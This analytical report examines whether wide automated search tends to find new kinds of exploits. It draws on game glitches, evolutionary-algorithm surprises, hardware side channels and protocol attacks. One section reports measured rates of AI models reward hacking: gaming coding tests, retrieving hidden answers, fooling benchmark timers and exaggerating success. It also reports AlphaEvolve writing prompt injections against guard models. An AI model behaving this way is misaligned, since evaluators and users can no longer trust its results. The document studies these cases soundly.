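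4. The processor jumps to that address and reaches memory that holds data about the current game, such as the positions of objects on the screen. The console doesn't keep data separate from instructions, so the processor runs the data as a program.
5. The player has already moved objects to exact positions and is holding down chosen buttons, so the data form useful instructions. These can jump straight to the closing credits, or they can read more button presses and store them as a longer program.

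In January 2014, a team at the charity event Awesome Games Done Quick used a device to send prerecorded button presses to a real console. The presses turned *Super Mario World* into playable versions of *Pong* and *Snake*. Two years later, a player known as SethBling entered the code for a simple copy of *Flappy Bird* by hand.

This exploit goes much deeper than any of the agents' finds, because the speedrunners took control of the whole machine, while the Q\*bert policy only got a very high score. But the speedrunners also relied on known classes of flaw. The out-of-date slot number resembles a use-after-free, where a program keeps using a reference to something that no longer exists. Reading past the end of a table is another standard error. Running data as code was one of the ways the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988. People were surprised that someone could connect these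 errors using only Mario's movements.

### Why the players got deeper

The efforts behind these exploits were very unequal, and so was the information that each searcher had.

| Searcher | Effort | Information available | Deepest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agent, Q\*bert | 400 processors for 10 hours in each run | Screen and score | Nearly a million points, in some games |
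| Salimans and Chen's agent, Montezuma's Revenge | 128 graphics processors for two weeks | Screen, score and one recorded game | An unfamiliar but legitimate route |
| Mhammedi and Cohan's search, Montezuma's Revenge | Many copies of the game at once | Screen, score and saved positions | An endless supply of points |
| Speedrunners, *Super Mario World* | Many people over more than two decades | The game's memory and disassembled code, as well as the screen | Control of the console |

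Salimans and Chen's agent trained on about 50 billion frames, which is more than 26 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. But the amount of play matters less than how much a searcher learns from each attempt. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row and gets a reward only at the end. An agent that guesses needs about 2^N attempts, while the number of steps needed by one that starts from the last choice and works backwards grows only as N². For N = 40, 2^N is about a trillion and N² is 1,600.

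The Mario exploit has the same structure. Moving a shell to an exact position earns no points and looks like a waste of time until the rest of the setup is ready. A search that selects candidates by score therefore has no basis for keeping one that has completed only half of the setup.

Fans have disassembled all of *Super Mario World*, translating the numbers in the program into readable instructions. With these, a player can work backwards from the memory that would be useful to run, find a faulty lookup that leads there, and then work out how to get the right enemy into Yoshi's mouth. Each step is a much smaller puzzle than finding the whole exploit at once. ChildOfCv used the same sort of knowledge to explain the blinking pyramid, which the agent had found without any information about the game's memory.

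Players who make "tool-assisted" speedruns save the state of an emulated game, try something, and go back if it fails. *Go-Explore* and Mhammedi and Cohan's search also depend on being able to return to a saved state. As a Slashdot reader noted, speedrunners often take a glitch found with such tools and try to perform it by hand, so human players didn't find all their glitches through ordinary play.

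The comparison is also unfair to the agents in some ways. Their developers wanted good players, and several developers blocked bugs that turned up so that training could continue. Nobody seems to have trained one of these agents on *Super Mario World* with a success check based on where the processor was reading its instructions, which might have given some reward for half-finished exploits. The speedrunners' total effort must also have been enormous, although nobody has measured it, whereas the Q\*bert agent found its trick in one ten-hour run.

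The Atari cases, however, offer little support for premise 4. The best evidence that an agent found something players hadn't is one bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Like box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, it was surprising but not obviously a new kind of exploit. Players had already found the treasure room curse, and some had probably seen the blinking pyramid. Where people had years to search and could read the code, they went further than any of these agents. The agents' clearer advantage was that they could find a bug in hours or days and repeat it until it raised their score. That speed would matter a great deal to a defender who has just released a system and is counting on having time to fix it.

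## How often broad search finds an exploit, and how often a new kind

Premise 3 is that broad search routinely finds new kinds of flaws. This combines the claim that searches routinely find exploits with the claim that those exploits routinely belong to classes nobody had described. The first claim can be true without the second, because a search could find many exploits that all belong to known classes.

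### What a collection of stories can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, not all of them exploits, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

We can't get a rate from these numbers because nobody knows how many researchers read the call, how many experiments they had run, or how many of those went as planned. A researcher whose algorithm had produced a decent antenna without any surprises had no reason to reply. The 90 submissions could have come from 200 experiments, which would make such surprises common, or from 100,000, which would make them rare.

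The diversity of the anecdotes shows that exploits turn up in many settings. Lehman and colleagues write that it shows how common such results are, but that doesn't follow. Their better argument is that cases go unpublished, because a researcher who discovers that an algorithm has exploited a bug usually treats it as a nuisance, fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result. They also think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to reward and what they actually rewarded. This is the judgement of more than 50 people with direct experience, so it deserves some weight even without a count.

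The collection leaves out most exploits, which makes them look rarer than they are, and it favours striking ones, which makes the typical exploit look stranger than it is. The bias towards striking exploits is useful for judging novelty, because if even those mostly belong to known classes, the ordinary, unreported ones probably do too.

One of the 32 stories describes a striking exploit of a familiar kind. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn by trial and error which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had just earned a reward. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order, a precaution experimental psychologists have taken for generations.

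However, a few new classes of bug may have gone unrecognised, because someone who fixes a bug in an afternoon doesn't ask whether its class is new.

Researchers have reported every run for a few experiments, such as the three training runs on Q\*bert, one of which found the blinking pyramid, and Bird and Layzell's 20 attempts to evolve an oscillator. But these experiments have too few runs and differ too much to give a general rate.

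### Why wide search favours exploits

Some simple arithmetic shows why exploits might be common among the results of a search even if they are rare among the candidates. Suppose that honest candidates, the ones that do the task as intended, have scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 10. If the search tries N candidates independently and p is the proportion of exploits, the chance that it meets at least one exploit is

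1 − (1 − p)^N

| Candidates tried | Best honest score, on average | Chance of meeting an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 99.995% |

When a search has 100 candidates, the winner is honest 99 times out of 100, but when it has 100,000, the winner is an exploit in all but about one search in 22,000. The candidates come from the same source, and only the size of the search differs. The best honest score rises very slowly as the search grows, and it would take about 10²³ honest candidates to expect a single score of 10. But the chance of finding an exploit grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates until it approaches certainty.

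An exploit must also score far above ordinary solutions for the search to return it. If it scored 3 instead of 10, about 135 of the 100,000 candidates would beat it without exploiting anything. The search would find about ten exploits but return none of them, and the experimenters would never learn that their test had a flaw. The exploits that people tell stories about are therefore mostly the ones with very high scores.

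Real optimizers differ from this example because they build on their best candidates instead of drawing each one from scratch. This lets them reach some exploits in stages. It also lets a single lucky discovery spread through a whole population, as descendants of the candidate that found the exploit replace candidates that don't use it.

### When more trials don't help

A large search can still be hopeless if the target is tiny and the success check doesn't show whether a guess is close. For example, a 128-bit encryption key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With a good cipher, a guess that is wrong in one place fails just as completely as one that is wrong everywhere. Trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10 billion billion years.

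Now suppose the check reported how many of the 128 bits were right. An attacker could flip one bit at a time, keep each flip that raised the count, and have the key in at most 129 guesses. The number of possible keys is the same, and only the feedback has improved. Security engineers therefore worry about side channels, which leak information through timing or other physical behaviour. For example, a password check that takes slightly longer whenever the first few characters are right unintentionally reveals partial progress.

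Thompson's circuit shows the same difference in a real search. A string of 1,800 bits has about 10⁵⁴² possible values, and his search tested about 250,000 of them. Even the best circuit in the first population scored above zero only because of noise in the measurement. But tiny improvements raised the score, unlike in his earlier, failed experiments, which used pass-or-fail scoring. Thompson says that developing a suitable way to score candidates can itself be difficult.

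With only a yes or no to go on, a blind search needs exploits that are common enough to hit by chance.

### What raises the rate

The rate of exploits depends on the search and its target. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a recent example, is an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model instead of random edits to change programs, and an automatic evaluator to score the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Their experience and the older cases suggest four conditions that make exploits more likely.

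1. Trials are numerous and cheap. AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that were themselves search methods, so one slow call to the language model could set off a fast run through millions of candidates. On one fairly simple problem, the researchers beat the best published result with a cheap model for a few dollars.
2. Feedback is graded. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they touch each other. The researchers could have scored each arrangement by the number of cylinders that touched. They used the distances between the cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.
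3. The medium is rich, so that candidates can affect many parts of the system. A program can delete files or sleep, as GenProg's did, while a list of numbers can only be a good or bad list of numbers. A rich medium also offers more ways to succeed, and Thompson observes that "the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find".
4. Nobody has tested the target thoroughly. An early search collects the flaws that a few odd inputs would have revealed. Each repair then makes exploits scarcer, unless the repair adds a flaw of its own, as Krcah's second attempt to score jumping did.

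These conditions can conflict. Thompson spent five seconds on each test. Shorter tests would have allowed more trials, but noise might have hidden the small improvements the search depended on, and he didn't know whether the search would still have worked.

A better generator of candidates doesn't always make a search better. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones. They suggest that the weaker models added variety, though their ideas were generally worse. A capable system may favor a narrow range of candidates, and some exploits lie among candidates that a sensible programmer would never try.

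### How often AI systems exploit their tests

Researchers often say an AI system is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Several groups have measured how often this happens, and Rogero (2026) collects their results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The following rates come from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models; Cursor, which makes a code editor; and Transluce, a research group.

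| Measured by | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | Attempts at an optimisation task that involved reward hacking | 80% |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to hack tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test | About 80% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, on a set of software tasks, that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
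| Transluce, August 2026 | Records of real coding sessions with severe cases of exaggerating success or evading oversight | Nearly 2% |

Averaging these figures would be misleading because their units differ. The first two rows count attempts, the third counts only successes, and the fourth counts sessions with ordinary users and includes misleading statements that exploit no flaw in a test. Cursor also used another AI model to judge which answers were retrieved. A survey of reward hacking also has a selection problem, because a team that finds a rate of 80% has more to report than one that finds none.

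METR's 2025 experiment also varied the instructions, and the rate stayed high under every version. It was 95% when the instructions asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, 80% when they said not to cheat and 70% when they said not to reward hack. All the rates are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts. If so, chance could easily shift a rate by 9 percentage points, and the differences between versions don't mean much.

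METR has not published a cheating percentage for its most recent test, but METR (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended enormously on how METR treated the cheating.

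| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longer tasks, which implies that it had flagged every attempt at those tasks as cheating.

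The rate counts only detected cheating, so the true rate is higher if METR missed any. But METR's definition of cheating covers forbidden strategies as well as bugs, so some of the attempts may have broken a rule without exploiting a flaw.

METR's examples are not new in kind. In one, the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained the source code that described the expected answer. Both are failures to keep a secret, which security engineers have catalogued for decades.

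Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, apart from OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which introduces a test for such cheating, reports the same pattern except in Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which introduces another test, reports the opposite pattern. Rogero also reports that Kunvar Thaman found that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder versions. One possible reason, based on the earlier arithmetic, is that even an exploit with a modest score can win when a task is too hard for honest attempts to score well.

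### Programs that fooled a timer

Systems that optimize code provide a more precise count. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. The reward was the programs' measured speed. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs written for the KernelBench benchmark (32.8%) exploited a gap in how it measured time, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. After the team corrected the timing and added other safeguards, the final version had an average speed-up of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

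The 32.8% is a proportion of the programs that training produced, not of everything the model tried. These proportions can differ greatly. In the worked example with 100,000 trials, exploits make up only 0.01% of the candidates but are almost certain to win. The 82 programs also aren't separate discoveries, because one model wrote them all and could apply the trick to other tasks after training had rewarded it on one. For premise 3, they count as one flaw in one piece of timing code.

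Li and colleagues write that researchers can't anticipate such problems before training and discover them only during it. That may be true of this particular flaw, but the class of flaw was familiar. A graphics processor can keep working after the main program has moved on, and programmers have long known to wait for it to finish before stopping the timer. KernelBench's timing code included this precaution but implemented it incompletely.

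The model also learned to make the tasks smaller and to reuse old results. GitHub users spotted another trick, which delayed the work until after the timing had finished. All of these are known ways to mismeasure speed, and people who write benchmarks sometimes do them by accident.

When a speed-up looked suspiciously large, the team measured it again on another processor of the same type and accepted it only if the two results were within 10% of each other. This is a good way to remove lucky measurements, but a program that makes the timer give a false result once will probably do so again on the second processor.

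The other safeguard capped how far any reward could stand out from the average, at 1.5 standard deviations. In the worked example, such a cap would give an exploit that scores 10 the same reward as the best 7% of honest candidates. The cap works even if nobody knows what the exploit is. But it only weakens the incentive, and the team still needed to repair the timer.

### Loopholes in mathematics

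Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve but give no rate. The system sometimes found loopholes in the programs that checked its answers. Some of these programs tested a condition at only a limited number of points, although it had to hold everywhere.

Suppose, for example, that a function must never be negative, and that the checker looks only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

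f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

passes, because it equals zero at every one of those points. Everywhere else it is negative. Checking too few points is a standard error in numerical work, and engineers who record sound or images have a well-developed theory of what can go wrong between samples. The loophole is new only in the sense that nobody had noticed it in that checker.

In another case, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by writing a program that could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards and then open one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third was truthful only about one of the doors. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee $110 if the guards followed their rules, but the program earned only $83 on average because the models couldn't reliably answer the convoluted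 questions.

Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began writing questions meant to override the guards' instructions, and the average rose to $96, $98, $103 and finally $110. The search could improve the attack in steps because a question that confused the guards in a slightly more useful way earned slightly more money.

AlphaEvolve's notes described the approach as "prompt injection", a term people had used for this class of attack since 2022. The language model supplied a known class from its training, and the search found a version that worked. An exploit can therefore surprise the people running an experiment even when the system itself uses an established name for its class.

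### How often the exploit is a new kind

None of the exploits that METR, Li and Georgiev describe is a good candidate for a new class. They do support the weaker half of premise 3, because under the right conditions exploits are routine and sometimes the most common result.

Widening a search that often finds exploits doesn't necessarily make it return new classes often. Suppose that one exploit in 1,000 in the worked example belongs to a new class. This figure is invented, because nobody has measured the proportion. A search of 100,000 candidates would include about ten exploits, with about a 1% chance that at least one is new. A search of 100 million would include about ten new ones and nearly 10,000 of known kinds. If they all score 10, the score doesn't favor the new ones, and the winner is new only one time in 1,000, however much larger the search gets.

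An exploit is more likely to be new if defenders have already removed the known kinds, as the argument about attackers assumes. Only one candidate in 10 million is then an exploit, but every exploit is new, and a search of 100 million candidates will almost certainly find at least one. The defenders have to be extremely thorough, though. If they miss just 1% of the known kinds, about one candidate in a million is still a familiar exploit, and these outnumber the new ones by ten to one.

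Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what repeated repairs can look like. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing until the test was over.

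Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to use their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, at random. An organism that used them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

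After Ofria blocked the first exploit, the search found a different one. But the second was also a familiar kind, since anyone who runs spot checks knows that a person who misbehaves only occasionally may get through. Ofria had closed one loophole, not every known class of them, so his system was much less thoroughly checked than the target in the argument. The same is true of the other cases, where researchers mostly fixed whatever the search had just exploited.

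Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, a search driven by a language model, did best on results that were within reach of current mathematics but required finding the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight. If exploits are similar, such a search should be good at combining known classes of exploit and less good at finding new ones.

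However, finding a new class of exploit may not require insight. The best candidate so far, the unexplained way Thompson's circuit stored the length of a pulse, came from a search that made random changes to a string of bits and measured the results on a real chip, without using any ideas about electronics.

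## Who discovers new attack classes in computer security: people and automated search

Old video games were easy to exploit because their programmers had little reason to keep players out of the console's memory. The designers of processors, memory chips and network protocols did try to keep users away from each other's data, so these systems are a better test of premise 4, that human attackers seldom find the flaws that broad search finds. But people discovered the two most famous new classes of hardware attack, and automated searches have mostly worked within classes that people had already described.

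### Two classes that people opened

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Rapidly opening and closing the same row many times can disturb the cells in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which memory each one may use, on the assumption that reading one address does not change any other. With Rowhammer, a program that reads only its own memory can change memory that belongs to another program. *RowHammer* (2016), by Kim, Daly and colleagues, summarises the 2014 paper that made the effect widely known. The team tested 129 memory modules and produced such errors in 110 of them, the oldest of which dated from 2010.

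The team found Rowhammer while studying reliability. According to Mutlu's *Retrospective* (2023), his group had worked since late 2010 on what goes wrong in memory chips as their cells shrink, and had built its own equipment to test them. The group also knew that reading one part of a flash memory chip can disturb the rest, and wanted to know whether DRAM had the same problem. Mutlu and three students worked on these questions at Intel in 2012, and that summer they began testing for Rowhammer systematically. One conference rejected the resulting paper in 2013, and the next accepted it, though two of its six reviewers voted against. The paper suggested that someone could use the effect to take over a computer, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, built the first such attack in 2015.

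Mutlu writes that people in the chip industry already knew about Rowhammer in 2012, though nobody had published a thorough study. They may have treated it as a fault that occasionally corrupts data, which engineers handle differently from a hole that an attacker can use on purpose. Defenders outside the industry had no description to work from before 2014, so by the standard proposed earlier, Rowhammer was a new class of attack for nearly everyone who had to defend a computer.

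Spectre exploits how modern processors predict which way a program will branch. The processor continues along the predicted path before it has the answer, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Suppose a program checks that a number is within range before using it to look something up. An attacker can get the processor to predict that an out-of-range number will pass the check and look up something secret. The processor later undoes the results, but as *SoK* (2021) explains, it doesn't undo changes to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The attacker can learn what entered the cache by timing later reads, and work out the secret from that.

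*Spectre Attacks* (2018), by Paul Kocher and his co-authors, described "a new class of microarchitectural attacks" and used one to read the entire memory of a test program. It also showed that code in a web page could do something similar inside a browser. The attacks built on timing attacks, which Kocher had described in 1996, and on branch prediction, which processors had used for decades. The new idea was that work the processor had discarded could leave a readable trace.

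*Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) notes that several people had this idea at almost the same time. Jann Horn of Project Zero reached it in 2017 by studying Intel's processor manuals, and Kocher by asking what security chip makers had given up to gain speed. Years of research on cache timing had probably helped all of them. People can also be slow to find such attacks, since processors with this weakness had been on sale for about twenty years by then.

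### Researchers and criminals

Horn, Kocher and Mutlu all had good reasons to look for something new, because a researcher can build a career on discovering a new class of attack but has little to publish after finding another buffer overflow. A criminal can make as much money from a stolen password or a known, unpatched flaw as from a new class of attack, and at much lower cost. Mutlu counts tens of research papers that build attacks on Rowhammer, but no criminal campaign is publicly known to have relied on Rowhammer or Spectre.

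Criminals do adopt new methods that other people discovered, when those methods are useful and take few resources. In August 2021 academic researchers described a new way to flood a victim with traffic by bouncing it off firewalls. Vumetric's *Hackers Begin Weaponizing TCP Middlebox Reflection for Amplified DDoS Attacks* (2022) relays a report from Akamai, an internet company, that attackers were using the method about six months later. NSFOCUS's *Research and Analysis of Middlebox-based TCP Reflective Amplification Attacks* describes another such attack, on one of the security firm's customers.

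This division has exceptions. SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a web form, first appeared in print in a hackers' magazine in 1998. Intelligence agencies also have the motive and the money for original research. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used a Microsoft certificate forged with a variant of a cryptographic attack that academics had published only in another form. Attackers who find something new also have good reason to keep it secret, so they are probably more inventive than the public record suggests.

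Premise 4 may therefore be true of criminals but not of people in general. If criminals seldom find new attack classes because they seldom look, a system that has withstood them for years has mostly withstood known methods. Its record would then be little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who did look, whether a machine or a university research group.

### A protocol that stood for 17 years

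People can also miss a flaw in plain view. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. The following description leaves out the steps for fetching encryption keys.

1. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends the number back with a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
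3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it.

Each side seems to have proved its identity by decrypting something nobody else could. In a later paper, Burrows, Abadi and Needham offered a formal proof that the protocol was correct.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) describes an attack that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Lowe found it with a model checker, a program that tries every sequence of events a formal description allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. The attack needs a dishonest user, called Charlie in Lawrence Paulson's account, *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022). When Alice starts a session with Charlie, he passes her first message on to Bob under her name. Charlie can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who thinks it is Charlie's own, decrypts Bob's number and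 sends it to Charlie. Charlie then sends the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe fixed the protocol by adding Bob's name to the reply, so that Alice would notice it hadn't come from Charlie.

Lowe had to give the model checker a good deal. He described one honest initiator and one honest responder, each with a single session, and he stated the rule to check: Bob may complete a session with Alice only if Alice has taken part in one with Bob. He also described an intruder who can intercept, replay and invent messages. In a proof that accompanies the search, he sets out exactly what such an intruder can produce. Let S be the messages the intruder has seen, and let S ⊢ m mean that he can produce the message m. He can repeat anything in S, join messages together and split them apart. The other two rules cover encryption:

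if S ⊢ m and S ⊢ k, then S ⊢ {m}ₖ

if S ⊢ {m}ₖ and S ⊢ k⁻¹, then S ⊢ m

Here {m}ₖ is m encrypted with the key k, and k⁻¹ is the key that decrypts it. The search can find only attacks that a chain of these rules can express, so it would miss one that relies on measuring how long Bob takes to answer.

Lowe also assumed that the intruder was a legitimate user with whom honest people might start a session, and the attack depends on this assumption. As Meadows explains in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, the earlier proof relied on a logic in which participants never give away secrets, which excludes a dishonest insider like Charlie. So Lowe supplied the dishonest insider, and the machine worked out what he could do.

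Meadows then analysed the same protocol with a different tool, built at the US Naval Research Laboratory, which starts from an insecure state and works backwards. It reproduced Lowe's attack and found others. In one, Alice's computer accepts a random number as somebody's name. Lowe's model treated names and random numbers as different types, so his search could not have found this attack. Meadows attributes the extra attacks to differences in assumptions, and says they don't necessarily show a weakness in Lowe's tool.

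This is good evidence that a search can find what experts, including one of the protocol's designers, have missed. It is weaker evidence of a new kind of flaw, because Meadows classes the attack as a man-in-the-middle attack, which was already a well-known type. It is also hard to say how many people had seriously tried to break the protocol in those 17 years. Meadows mentions that Needham and Schroeder's other protocol, which uses private keys, was more famous.

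### Evolving ways past a censor

*Geneva* (Bock, Hughey and colleagues, 2019) is one of the stronger candidates for an automated search that found new attack classes in security. It used an evolutionary algorithm to get past national censorship systems such as China's Great Firewall. Much of this censorship works by inspecting copies of the traffic and breaking the connection when a forbidden word appears. The censor has to keep a record of each connection, and it simplifies the records because there are so many connections. If a user's computer sends data that the censor and the website interpret differently, the censor can lose track of the connection. Before *Geneva*, researchers had been finding such tricks by hand, usually after long study of one censor.

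The Geneva team had to decide what the algorithm could vary. Letting it flip any bit in any message would eventually reach every possible trick but take far too long, and if it could only recombine published tricks, it would probably find little that was new. The team chose four operations on packets, the small units in which data cross a network: duplicating a packet, splitting it, altering its header and dropping it. According to the project's website, the key to success was a score that steered the search towards tricks that left the user's own connection undamaged.

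In laboratory tests, Geneva rediscovered 30 of 36 published tricks within hours. The other six needed operations it didn't have, such as changing the text of a web request or pausing for 40 to 240 seconds. The pauses illustrate how a search prior works, since waiting is about the simplest thing a person might try, but no amount of evolution could produce it from Geneva's four operations.

Bock and colleagues sort their results into "species", "subspecies" and "variants". A species is a group of tricks that exploit the same type of weakness in a censor, which is close to what this report calls a failure class. In 27 experiments against the Great Firewall, Geneva found four species and eight subspecies, and five of the subspecies were new. Across all their experiments, the team counted two species that nobody had described before.

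Those two are reasonable candidates for new classes, but narrow ones. Earlier researchers had argued that no monitoring system can reconstruct every connection exactly as the receiving computer does. A designer who had read them would have known to look for differences between the monitor's reconstruction and the receiver's, but not which differences to look for. People identified the general weakness and supplied the operations for exploiting it, and the search found particular types of mismatch that they had overlooked.

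The 2021 flooding attack came from the same tool. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a request with a forged return address, so the reply goes to the victim. If the reply is much larger than the request, the attacker can flood the victim with little effort. Most web traffic uses TCP, a protocol that seems to prevent this. Before a server sends any content, the other side has to repeat a random number the server has just sent. That number goes to the victim's address, so the attacker has to guess it, with about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

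Bock, Alaraj and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification*, realised that the reply could come from a middlebox instead of the server. Middleboxes are devices, such as firewalls, that sit between the two ends of a connection. They often send their own page when they block a request, and they tend to tolerate missing packets because they may see only one direction of the traffic. The researchers changed Geneva's starting packet and its score, then ran Geneva against 184 censoring middleboxes.

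The team first scored results by dividing bytes received by bytes sent. This sometimes led the search to collect many small replies from the server at the far end, when the team wanted large ones from the middlebox, so they changed the score to ignore replies without content. The search then got a response from 178 of the 184 middleboxes, and 169 of them sent back more than they had received, in one case 7,455 times as much. The search found five basic packet sequences that worked.

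The search had again exploited a loosely written score, which the researchers had to correct to direct the search where they wanted. They had also chosen the goal, the type of device and the kind of request. Bock and colleagues describe the result as the first TCP attack of this type to go beyond the opening packet of a connection. That novelty came mainly from their idea of targeting middleboxes, and the algorithm found what the middleboxes would accept. In APNIC's *Weaponizing middleboxes for TCP reflected amplification* (2021), the team describes Geneva as essentially a fuzzer for networks, which seems a fair description of its contribution.

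### Searching processors for side channels

After Spectre, several groups tried to automate the search for side channels in processors, using measurements from real chips, as Thompson's experiment did. Automated search is promising here because manufacturers don't fully document how their processors work inside and nobody can test every combination of instructions by hand.

*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) searches for timing side channels using a template based on known ones, which have three steps. They put some part of the processor into a known state, change that state, and then time an instruction to see whether the state has changed. Osiris tries different instructions in each step, runs each combination with and without the middle step, and reports a candidate if the last instruction's timing differs noticeably between the two runs. Further tests remove false alarms.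 The search is blind because the team knew of no useful feedback to guide it.

On one Intel processor, Osiris had 3,377 usable instructions, which gives about 38.5 billion combinations of three. Trying them all took nearly five days. Over 21 days on several processors, it found four previously unreported side channels. It also produced many duplicates. On another processor, it reported 68,597 side channels, which the software then sorted into 16 groups.

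Osiris can find only side channels that fit its template. Weber and colleagues list twelve known side channels and say Osiris cannot find seven of them, because they need several instructions in one step, particular memory addresses, or two programs running side by side. Allowing two instructions in each step would raise the number of combinations to about 1.5 × 10²¹, which would take roughly 500 million years to search at the original speed. The researchers also removed all branch instructions, partly because others had already studied them thoroughly.

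People had therefore supplied the pattern that these attacks follow and the class itself, timing side channels, which date from Kocher's work in 1996. But defenses against the known examples did not cover the whole class. One new attack defeated a protection that hides where the operating system keeps its code, and it worked on recent Intel processors that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks of that type. Others got around published methods for detecting or preventing side channels.

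AutoCAT, a 2022 system that uses reinforcement learning to attack a cache, has a less restrictive check. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) describes its agent, which can read a memory location and time the read, remove an item from the cache, let the victim program run, or guess which address the victim used. A guess ends the episode, and a correct guess earns a reward. The agent is not told to follow Osiris's three steps. AutoCAT rediscovered known attacks and found a variant that avoids one common method of detection.

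AutoCAT rewards its agent for learning the secret, without specifying how to learn it. But people had chosen to search the cache and had given the agent the actions that human attackers use on caches, so it could not have found a leak in another part of the processor.

In *μRL*, Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) used a reinforcement learning agent to search for relatives of Spectre and of Meltdown, a similar attack that exploits a processor's delay in responding to a forbidden read. They argue that random fuzzing explores the huge space of instructions poorly, so they use feedback from the processor to direct the search. On two Intel designs, their agent found instruction sequences that leaked data without triggering any fault or interrupt. These may be a new branch of the family, but Tol and colleagues call the results initial, and they had set the agent to search for attacks in that family.

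### A flaw that nobody had specified

Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors, is a better example of a search that found something its operator hadn't described. Tavis Ormandy found it by fuzzing in 2023, while working at Google, and explains how in *Zenbleed*.

The flaw concerns registers, the small stores that hold the data a processor is working on. When a program clears the upper half of a large register, the processor marks that half as zero instead of writing zeros, and frees the space for other uses. If the processor did this after wrongly guessing which instructions to run next, it has to undo the change. On Zen 2, it could remove the mark after other data had filled the space, and the program would then find another program's data in its register. Ormandy's demonstration read about 30 kilobytes per second from each processor core, which is fast enough to catch passwords as people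 log in.

Software fuzzers usually look for crashes, but this doesn't work for a processor, because crashing may be the correct response to a random program. Ormandy instead compared two versions of each random program. The second version had extra instructions that forced the processor to finish earlier operations before starting later ones. It ran more slowly, but both versions should end with the same values in the same places. If they don't, the processor has made an error.

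Like the energy check for simulated creatures, this comparison requires no theory about what the mistake might be. Ormandy also solved part of the feedback problem by using the processor's counters, which record internal events, and having his fuzzer favour programs that triggered interesting ones. This led the fuzzer, without any hint from him, to an obscure optimisation that turned out to be necessary for the flaw.

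AMD and its competitors fuzz their own products extensively, so Ormandy wondered why nobody had found Zenbleed earlier. He suggests that his lack of training in electrical engineering gave him a fresh perspective. If so, the decisive difference between his search and the manufacturers' was how he designed it.

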